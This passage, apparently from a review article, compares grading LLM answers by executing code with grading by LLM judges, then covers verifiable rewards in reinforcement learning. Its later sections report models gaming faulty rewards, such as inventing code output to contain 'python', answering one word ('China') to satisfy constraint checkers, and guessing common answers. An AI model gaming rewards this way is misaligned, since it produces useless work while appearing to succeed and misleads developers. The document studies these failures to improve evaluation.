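A judge that has the reference answer may not use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports failures that come from the judge's own knowledge. Ignoring the reference could occasionally give a fairer verdict when the instruction is faulty. For example, a judge that read the heap instruction from the fourth section might accept 3 for `max_heap_size`, although the program returns 2. But it might do so inconsistently, accepting 3 from one model and rejecting it from another.

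Matching answers also does not detect when a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, prompts the judge to disregard any reasoning and compare only the final answer with the reference.

Without the reference output, the judge has to work out the right answer itself. A prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) tells the judge to analyse a maths problem and decide whether a solution is correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing two assistants' answers. With a derived instruction, the judge would have to carry out every step without running the code, and the test is meant to check whether models can do that correctly.

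When a language model judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, its ability limits the scores it can give. Suppose a model followed all of LogicIFEval's instructions perfectly. A judge as capable as GPT-5 would pass it on about 85% of the instructions, and one as capable as GPT-4o on about 21%, because those are the shares GPT-5 and GPT-4o get right themselves. The judge could also pass a wrong answer if it made the same mistake as the model, such as leaving a loop one round early.

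This may be too pessimistic, because checking someone else's working can be easier than solving the problem from scratch. A judge could also write a program from the instruction and run it. That would probably work well, but it is still grading by running code, with a rebuilt program in place of the original.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of grading by execution and grading by an LLM judge on code-derived instructions. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort errors, not to decide which answers were right. The comparison would be easy to run, since a judge could grade existing LogicIFEval answers without seeing the reference outputs. For now, the evidence has to come from other tasks.

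### Code and model verdicts on the same checks

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It tested voice agents on simulated calls to a utility company's billing line. Each caller makes two to four requests, such as setting up a payment plan. The grader checks what the agent said and did, including whether it quoted the plan before creating it.

Before the main test, Meyer and colleagues graded 97 calls both with a program and with two versions of GPT-5.6. On 744 checks, one version agreed with the program 99.1% of the time and the other 98.9%. Because agreement rates don't show which grader was correct, the researchers also reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the program was right in 8 and the model in 7.

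All of the program's errors came from parsing speech, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity. So the program must have been right in all 5 disagreements that didn't involve speech. In the other 10, the model was right 7 times. The models' errors included overlooking evidence and giving a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had just quoted.

The answer to a derived instruction is usually a few numbers or a list, which is more like a tool record than a spoken sentence. This favours grading by a program over grading by a language model, at least once the program has found the answer in the response.

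How the task is presented to a judge also matters. A judge agreed with the program on 76 of 88 calls when it worked from requirements in ordinary prose, and on 85 when it had explicit checks and the same evidence as the program. Meyer and colleagues changed the wording and the evidence together, so it isn't clear which helped more.

They also audited verdicts from the main test, which used only a language model as grader. They found no wrong verdicts in a sample of 72 calls, but 43 wrong failures and 1 wrong pass among 116 calls they already suspected. Some of these errors came from faulty records that would have misled any grader. But the second most common cause of wrong failures was mishandling a numerical tolerance, which a program can check in one line of code.

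### Agreement with people

When no program can check whether a response follows an instruction, researchers compare the language model's judgments with people's. An early test of this kind was LLMBar (2023), in which a judge sees difficult pairs of responses and picks the one in each pair that follows the instruction better. In newer tests, the judge often assesses one requirement at a time.

Language-model judges do well when both the requirement and the response are short. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) took constraints from real conversations and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview write answers that deliberately satisfied or broke them. Four judges classified 91.5% to 94.85% of the answers correctly. They recognised at least 98% of the violations but only 85% to 91% of the answers meant to comply.

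A judge's wrongful rejections matter more when a response has to pass several checks. The judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose for their main experiments accepted 88.3% of the compliant answers. Some of their conversations have three constraints in force at once. If the judge's errors were independent, it would pass a reply that meets all three only about 69% of the time.

The true figure may be higher, because some of the rejected answers may really have broken the constraint. Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset by hand, and satisfying a constraint is usually harder than breaking it. But they had already removed subjective constraints that judges tended to disagree on, so these judges would probably do worse on a request like "write a creative response".

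Language models grade long records less accurately than short ones. RuVerBench, the test set in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, has 2,458 checks with human labels. Some concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and others concern logs of coding agents, which average 49,400. A judge's score is the average of its percentage accuracy on satisfied requirements and on unsatisfied ones. The highest scores were 94.7 on the reports and 89.4 on the logs.

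People did about as well. Before the annotators resolved their disagreements, their labels scored 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the logs. So at least some of the difficulty comes from the task rather than from language models.

In one subtle example from the study, a user asks an assistant to paste a secret key from a file, and a hidden instruction tells the assistant to protect such keys without mentioning the rule. The assistant refuses but names the rule in its reply. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting its hidden instructions. It answered yes because the key stayed secret, but the human label was no.

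Judges have even more trouble deciding whether an agent followed its instructions over a whole task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts on 200 coding-agent runs with the majority label from three people. The judges agreed with the majority label only 68.5% to 72.0% of the time on whether the agent had done what the task required. The paper attributes this to the need to follow every action through a long log and work out the combined result. A judge without a reference output would have to do something similar to grade a derived instruction.

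On narrower questions, such as whether the agent had changed its computing environment unnecessarily, agreement reached 98%. That may be partly because such violations are rare, so a judge that never reported one would usually be right. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Lenient verdicts

A language model judge's mistakes are a bigger problem when they go in one direction than when they are random. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that tell a coding agent how to work, such as "reproduce the bug before you fix it". Five engineers labelled 480 checks, and the judge agreed with the majority 89.4% of the time.

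Some agreement would happen by chance, so Zhu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.78, which implies that *C* was about 52%. Kappa was 0.86 for checks that a simple rule could decide, but only 0.69 for checks on the order of actions or on which of two conflicting requirements took priority.

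Three patterns explain 87% of the disagreements, and in all three the judge was more lenient than the engineers:

- The agent met part of a requirement, and the judge passed it (41.2%).
- The agent did the right things in the wrong order, and the judge passed it (26.7%).
- The agent acknowledged a requirement in its final report without acting on it, and the judge passed it (19.4%).

The first two would be particularly damaging with derived instructions. In the potion example from the second section, doing two steps in the wrong order changed only `max_sz`, from 4 to 3. A judge might reasonably consider that answer close enough, but it fails the comparison with the program's output.

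Leniency may also explain some suspiciously high scores. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used functions to check format and GPT-4o-mini to judge qualities such as tone and consistency. According to the judge, five of the seven models never contradicted themselves, and the other two did so less than 1% of the time. Scores ranged from 7% to 99% when a function checked whether models had organised their text into lists. The judge gave marks out of 10, and a 5 was enough to pass, though its high scores may have been right because avoiding contradictions in a short marketing email isn't very hard. Its agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

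### Repeatability, explanations and cost

The table compares the methods for a derived instruction.

| | Executed answer | Judge with reference output | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each response | Compare values | Compare meanings | Carry out the procedure |
| Same verdict every time | Yes | Usually | Less likely |
| Cost for each response | Almost nothing | A short model call | A long model call |
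| Explanation of an error | Which value is wrong | Which value is wrong | A possible cause |
| Range of tasks | Tasks with a working program | Tasks with a known answer | Almost any task |

A language model judge can give different verdicts on identical text. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) reports that scores on one benchmark varied by up to 2% when the same judge regraded the same outputs. A difference that size could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Grading by running code removes this variation, although the model being tested may still answer differently on another run.

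Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict improves grading. On RuVerBench, most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, and the remaining mistakes were mostly those the judge made consistently. Different judges tend to make different mistakes. Among three of the strongest, the average overlap in errors was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs, so a panel of different models might do better than one model voting repeatedly.

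The prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. A stricter prompt raised one model's score on the coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Putting several checks in one request can save money, but with four or five checks per request, every model tested became less accurate on the logs, often by 10 points or more.

The main advantage of using a language model as a judge is that it can suggest what went wrong. Comparing a model's answer with the program's output shows only that the model answered 20 instead of 12, while a judge might point out that the model went back to an old total. But the judge's explanation can be wrong, as GPT-4.1's may have been when it sorted models' errors on LogicIFEval. A program can supply part of the explanation by recording its intermediate values. The first value that differs from the model's working shows where the error occurred, but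 not whether the model misread the text or made a slip.

Grading by a language model can be cheap, which weakens the cost argument for execution. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) paid a median of half a cent per judgement of a code change. At that price, judging one model's answers to all 3,050 of LogicIFEval's test inputs would cost about $15. A judge that had to work through the procedures would cost more because it would write much more.

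For large software projects, execution can take more work than grading with a language model, because someone has to set up an environment where each project's code will run. Gerek and colleagues developed their method partly to avoid this setup. The function behind a derived instruction usually needs only a standard Python installation.

### What a program can't grade

Many qualities that people want in a response have no reference output that a program could compute, such as the right amount of sympathy in a condolence letter or the relevance of advice to the person who asked for it.

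Checkers can also reward useless text. Zhou and Shbita tested an imaginary model that outputs "AAA" whatever the instruction. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, compared with 19.72 for GPT-2, a very old model, because "AAA" happens to satisfy some constraints on length, letters and keywords. A judge that read the responses would easily reject them.

Filler gets no credit on a derived instruction, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model could explain the result clearly to a customer.

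Judges can also find faults in code that passes its tests. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, an agent explores a software project and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good solution should meet. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A judge then reads a proposed change without running it and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is:

Score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

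One task was to stop the default sort order in Django, a framework for building websites, from affecting how a database groups its records. The proposed change mistakenly did the same to sort orders that a programmer had explicitly requested. The tests didn't check for this, so the change passed. The rubric did, and the change scored 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the project's own solution. However, most of that difference came from other criteria, some of which wrongly penalised the change.

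In another Django task, the tests were too strict. The task description reported a crash when someone entered an impossible year, but the tests required the program to return exactly "0-0-0", which wasn't in the description. None of the 15 systems passed, although nine had fixed the crash sensibly and got full marks from the judge.

This is the best case for using a judge with derived instructions, because a judge can accept any answer that the text allows.

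The same study also shows what judges miss when they don't run the code. One change scored 0.943 even though a badly indented line prevented the program from loading. In a third Django task, four changes had exactly the same effect, yet three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

The rubric scores agreed with the tests fairly well. When Gerek and colleagues compared a change that passed with one that failed the same task, the one that passed had the higher score about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreements occurred because the tests were wrong, so 83% isn't exactly the judge's accuracy.

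When the judge graded the same changes five times with the same rubric, its verdict varied on 4.8% of the criteria. Writing a new rubric had a larger effect, moving scores by about 0.11 on average. With a higher reasoning setting, the judge wrote about ten times as much but was no more consistent, and its verdicts varied on 6.9% of the criteria.

### Moving judgement to construction

Executed grading still relies on a language model's judgement, but at an earlier stage. For LogicIFEval, o4-mini made judgements when it wrote and reviewed the instructions, and after that no model had to decide whether an answer was right.

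Grading by running code leaves far fewer decisions to check than grading with a language model. LogicIFEval has 426 instructions, while 21 models answering its 3,050 test inputs produce 64,050 answers. People can read a good sample of the instructions, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators did, and any correction they make will benefit every later test. A language model judge that was accurate on older responses may not be as accurate on a new model's, which may differ in style or contain unfamiliar mistakes.

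The drawback of grading by running code is that mistakes in the instructions don't average out. A model can lose credit because of the false definition of `max_heap_size` every time someone runs the benchmark, and the results look trustworthy because they are consistent. A language model judge's random errors at least partly cancel over thousands of answers, but its leniency doesn't.

o4-mini wrote the instructions and was also one of the models tested on them, which could have biased the results in its favor. It passed 76.29% of them and came fourth, behind GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5-mini, so any advantage was too small to put it first. It may still have had a smaller advantage, for example if a model follows its own phrasing more easily.

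The advantage could extend to related models. The top five were all OpenAI reasoning models, just ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet, but they may have been the strongest models anyway. One test would be to have Claude or Gemini describe the same 426 functions and see whether the ranking changes. The reference outputs would stay the same, so any consistent change would come from the wording of the descriptions.

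LLM judges raise a similar concern, because they may favour models related to them. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare judges from different companies, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out this bias. Testing for it would mean grading all the responses again with another judge.

### Using both

Many benchmarks divide grading between programs and judges. Zhu and colleagues use rules to check, for example, which files an agent changed and whether it ran a forbidden command, and a judge for requirements that need interpretation. Do and colleagues use code to detect deleted files and altered functions, and a judge to decide whether the agent read the files it needed.

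Zhou and Shbita recommend the same division for diagrams that models write as code. A parser can check whether the code is valid, so the judge only has to assess whether the diagram makes sense. They also recommend reporting the two results separately. In one of their experiments, better prompts raised Llama 3.1-8B's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58, but its combined score fell, so the combined score alone would have hidden the improvement.

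Grading a derived instruction probably works best when a model finds the answer in the response and a program compares it with the reference output. This would give credit for "twelve" when the reference output is 12, without requiring the model to do any arithmetic. The model would have to copy the answer exactly as written, since it might otherwise correct a wrong one.

A judge could then check whether the instruction supports each answer that doesn't match. If the judge marks an answer as supported, a person should read the instruction. The judge wouldn't change any scores, so a lenient judge would add some reading but wouldn't let wrong answers pass. This would be a good way to find sentences like the false definition of `max_heap_size`.

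Some responses need both kinds of grading. Suppose a company gives a model a procedure for calculating refunds and asks it to write the customer a letter with the result. A program can check the amount, and a language model can judge whether the letter is clear and polite. The two grades should stay separate, because a polite letter doesn't make up for the wrong refund.

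## Executed answers as a training reward

Developers can also use a program's output to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. A reward is verifiable if a program, instead of a person or a learned model, computes it. For a derived instruction, the simplest verifiable reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference output and 0 if it doesn't.

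Faulty instructions matter more in a training set than in a benchmark, because they can change how the model behaves rather than just lower its score.

### From rewards to a better model

The most common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers with each other:

1. The model answers the same instruction and input several times.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference output and gives it a reward.
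3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which reflects how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
4. It raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the formula for the advantage. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

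*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58.

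| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The difficulty of the training instructions matters a lot. Training strongly reinforces a right answer when it is rare in its group, but the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers. If a model has a 5% chance of getting an instruction right, about two-thirds of its groups of eight answers will contain no right answer.

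The advantage also applies to the whole answer, so if a model skips a step and still gets the right output, training makes skipping that step more likely too.

### LogicIFTrain

Zhang and colleagues used LogicIFGen to make LogicIFTrain, a training set of 27,324 instructions. They started with Python solutions from CodeContests, a public collection of competitive-programming problems, and had GPT-5 write alternative solutions and more test inputs. The instructions range from simple to complicated, which probably helped training, since a small model would fail the hardest ones on nearly every attempt.

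They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 500 steps with groups of eight answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if the output and all the tracker values were right. The trained model did better on all of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LogicIFEval-mini | Derived instructions | 16.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 31.4 |
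| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 4.6 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 4.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 3.1 |

The gain on LogicIFEval-mini amounts to 17 of its 102 instructions. That is good evidence that the model got better at this kind of task, but LogicIFGen also generated the test instructions, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with their style. CodeContests includes problems from Codeforces, which supplied some of LogicIFEval's functions, so the two sets may overlap.

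The gains on GPQA-Diamond and HumanEval are small enough to be due to chance. A gain of 3.1 points on GPQA-Diamond means about six more correct answers out of 198 questions.

The result on ZebraLogic is much more striking, because the model improved nearly twice as much on the puzzles as on the task it was trained for. Practice in keeping track of values could plausibly help with puzzles that have many interacting clues. But the test settings may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues used the settings recommended by Qwen's developers on the other benchmarks, but on ZebraLogic they followed the benchmark's official protocol and had the model always choose the most likely next token. If the original model did unusually badly with that setting, part of the improvement may have come from fixing a problem that had little to do with logic.

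Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. One is that rewarding tracker values forces the model to give up shortcuts. The other is that loops, conditions and similar structures are building blocks for many kinds of reasoning. Both are reasonable, but testing them would take at least three more training runs:

- A run that rewards the output alone would show whether the trackers matter.
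- A run that gives the model the code instead of the text would show whether the English matters, or whether any practice at tracing programs has the same effect.
- A run with random rewards, or rewards for correct formatting alone, would show how much the model improves without learning to follow instructions.

Gupta and Joshi have good reason to recommend the last of these. They describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

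Qwen3-1.7B is a different model and may not behave this way, but a gain of 4.3 points on MATH-500 is still weak evidence that learning to follow derived instructions improves mathematical reasoning. Training a model from another family would help test this, though 44 of the 46 studies that train a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey use one from the Qwen family.

### Rewarding the steps

Tang and colleagues compared an output-only reward with one that also covers intermediate steps. Their method, ExecVerify, trains models to trace Python code rather than follow English instructions. They first ran an untrained 7-billion-parameter model ten times on each example and kept only the examples it got right at most three times, to exclude those too easy to learn from.

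During training, the model predicts the output and answers up to ten questions about the program's run, such as which line comes next or what value a variable has. The reward is:

Reward = 2 × ((1 − α) × *O* + α × *W*)

*O* is 1 if the output is right and 0 otherwise, *W* is the share of the other questions answered correctly, and α sets how much those questions count. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the reward is *O* + *W*. A model that gets the output and seven of the ten other questions right receives 1.7. It receives 0.7 if it gets the same seven right but the output wrong. This partial credit makes it less likely that a whole group will have the same reward, which would leave the model nothing to learn from that group.

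The table compares the two rewards after the same initial training on worked examples. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Output-only reward | Reward for output and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which line runs next | 51.4 | 73.0 |
| Predict variables during the run | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| Predict CRUXEval outputs | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| Predict LiveCodeBench outputs | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| Work backwards to CRUXEval inputs | 84.3 | 81.0 |
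| Average, including two other measures | 76.3 | 80.8 |

About 70% of the average gain comes from predicting the next line, one of the skills the new reward directly trained. The models' predictions of outputs barely improved. If trackers work similarly, removing them from LogicIFTrain's reward might have little effect on outputs. But learning the steps may help with other tasks. When Tang and colleagues then trained both models to write code, the one that had practised on steps averaged 57.1 on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for the other.

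Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at Meta, add plain language to this kind of training in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. They recorded what happened line by line when a program ran on one input, and had Qwen3-32B turn the record into prose. LogicIFGen instead describes a program's rules before anyone chooses an input. For the potion function, LogicIFGen's text explains when to take a number out of the bag, while theirs would describe how −5 went in and came out again.

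They produced about 80 million of these explanations and trained models to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for predicting a program's output correctly and −1 for getting it wrong. GRPO would compute the same advantages from rewards of 1 and 0, because it measures each reward relative to the group.

Before reinforcement learning, the explanations raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on CRUXEval from 37.5 to 68.0. They still helped afterwards, though less. At predicting the outputs of competition programs from LiveCodeBench, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.4 with the explanations and 57.1 without, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.7 with them and 75.7 without. The scores before and after reinforcement learning come from different tests, so it isn't clear how much of the explanations' benefit it replaced. The trained models could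 also check their own code by predicting what it would return on sample tests, and using these checks to choose among several solutions improved their results by up to 5.5 points.

Maimon and colleagues kept an explanation if it ended with the right output, so some of the explanations they kept may contain mistakes in the middle. A model that imitates these explanations could learn the mistakes.

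The models in both studies read code, so neither study shows whether derived instructions are better training material than the programs they came from. A direct test would be to train one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on LogicIFTrain's texts and another on its code, then run both on the same benchmarks. The original training took only four GPUs, so this test shouldn't need much hardware.

### Rewarding the wrong reading

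A defective instruction can teach a model to misread. The heap instruction from the fourth section defines `max_heap_size` as the most triples ever in the heap, which is 3 when *n* is 6, but the program returns 2. Suppose a training set included this instruction and a model answered it eight times. Six answers followed the definition and reported 3, the other two reported 2, and all eight were right about everything else.

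The six answers that followed the definition would each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58. The two that didn't would each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1.73. Training would then make the model less likely to use the definition it was given.

If all eight answers had been 3, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. A defective instruction harms training when the model sometimes gives the program's answer.

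A model probably won't see the same instruction often enough to learn much about that one heap, but it could learn a general habit, such as trusting numbered steps over summaries. This habit would help on LogicIFEval, where both defective instructions examined in the fourth section had correct detailed steps and a wrong summary. It could hurt when a person writing instructions gets a step wrong but summarises the goal correctly.

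Zhang and colleagues describe human checks of LogicIFEval but not of LogicIFTrain. The checks suggested that 1% to 7% of LogicIFEval's instructions are defective. The same rate in LogicIFTrain would mean roughly 270 to 1,900 defective instructions.

### How much error training tolerates

Researchers usually describe a faulty reward by two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines them:

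*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A reward that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a *J* of 0.7. If the errors are random, the theory predicts that a model will still improve when *J* is above zero, but more slowly, and will get worse when *J* is below zero. In experiments on programming tasks, the switch from improving to getting worse occurred at zero, as predicted.

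An average *J* can hide defective instructions. In the heap example, if we count answers that follow the definition as right, the reward rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, so *J* is −1. If 3% of a training set had this defect and the rest were perfect, each error rate would be about 3% and *J* would still be high, at about 0.94.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training could tolerate a lot of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Reversing every result also reverses every advantage, so if this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is:

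(1 − *p*) × *A* − *p* × *A* = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

With *p* at 20%, the push is still in the right direction and 60% as strong. At the tested error rates up to 20%, the model's final score was within 1 point of its score with correct rewards. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. These estimates are fairly uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. Reversing the results of individual answers seemed to do more damage, though only a few training runs tested this.

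Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors every time the model returned to an exercise, so a correct reward on one attempt could offset a misleading one on another. But a defective instruction produces the same misleading reward every time, and the researchers note that their experiments don't cover these repeated errors.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) does cover persistent errors. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems after replacing some or all of the correct answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training on only wrong answers was no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box. Earlier researchers had reported much less harm from wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16%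 of those researchers' supposedly wrong answers were right.

They also studied a task that closely resembles derived instructions, in which a model translates an English question into a database query and earns a reward if its query returns the same result as the reference query. They checked 600 examples from a widely used training set and had to correct 372 (62%). Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals made five models 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate.

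LogicIFTrain probably has far fewer errors than that, and its errors may do less damage than Zhu and Kang's wrong mathematics answers. The same model had produced those answers before training, so it was already inclined to give them and often earned a reward for doing so. A defective derived instruction may have a reference output that the model never produces, and then it only wastes a group of answers.

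### Rewards a model can exploit

The type of error in a reward can matter more than how common it is. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a reward for long sums with decimals. One of their models was the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the same size as the model trained on LogicIFTrain.

| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
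| Random wrong verdicts | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

"Certainly" did limited harm because the model could put it at the start of an otherwise sensible answer. To include "python", the model learned to write code and invent the result. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct reward.

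Exact comparison with a reference output avoids most of these errors, but it can still reward guessing. Suppose a function returns "yes" for 90% of its inputs, and a model that works through the steps gets 70% of them right. Always answering "yes" would earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for following the instruction, so training would favour guessing. Requiring tracker values makes it much harder to earn reward by guessing.

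In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained a model on programming exercises whose tests accept some incorrect programs. They report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed the model's accuracy on separate tests.

It can be hard to tell from the training reward alone whether a model is improving or exploiting grading errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers generally can't detect rewarded wrong answers from what they observe during training. They need extra information, such as checks of whether a sample of rewarded answers is correct. LogicIFTrain's steadily rising reward is therefore less informative than the trained model's scores on other benchmarks.

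Wrongly rejecting answers is a more common problem when a program compares final answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of those had been rejected for their language, format or notation. Derived instructions mostly ask for whole numbers and lists, which leave less room for such differences.

### Rewards that ignore the task

Checkers test only the constraints, so training a model on their results can teach it to neglect the task. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to put the constraint ahead of the task. They were trying to fix models' overfitting to IFEval, so they created IFTrain, a set of 29 new constraints with checkers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on these and IFEval's constraints. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which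 uses constraints it wasn't trained on. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Some overfitting also remained. For instance, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the exact range. Derived instructions may need similar variety, with programs from outside programming competitions and descriptions from several models.

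In October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues showed that a model can earn full reward while neglecting the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, with a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint and almost nothing otherwise. Over the first 180 steps, the reward rose to its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and earned the full reward.

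To prevent this, Goldstein and colleagues built LIFT-Train, a training set whose reward also covers what each section of a document has to discuss. A model trained on it kept a median answer length of at least 389 words. The table shows how each training set changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores, in percentage points. ComplexBench and AdvancedIF both cover more than form.

| Benchmark | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
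|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on the benchmarks it resembles. The changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench favour LIFT-Train but are small, so its much healthier answer lengths are better evidence in its favour. The two sets also have different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

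A filler answer like "China" would get no reward on an instruction derived from code, but rewarding only the output does not train a model to explain its result clearly.

Adding a judge to the reward, as Goldstein and colleagues did, introduces the judge's errors. Their judge accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had marked as failing. The model didn't noticeably exploit these errors in 390 steps of training, but it might in a longer run.
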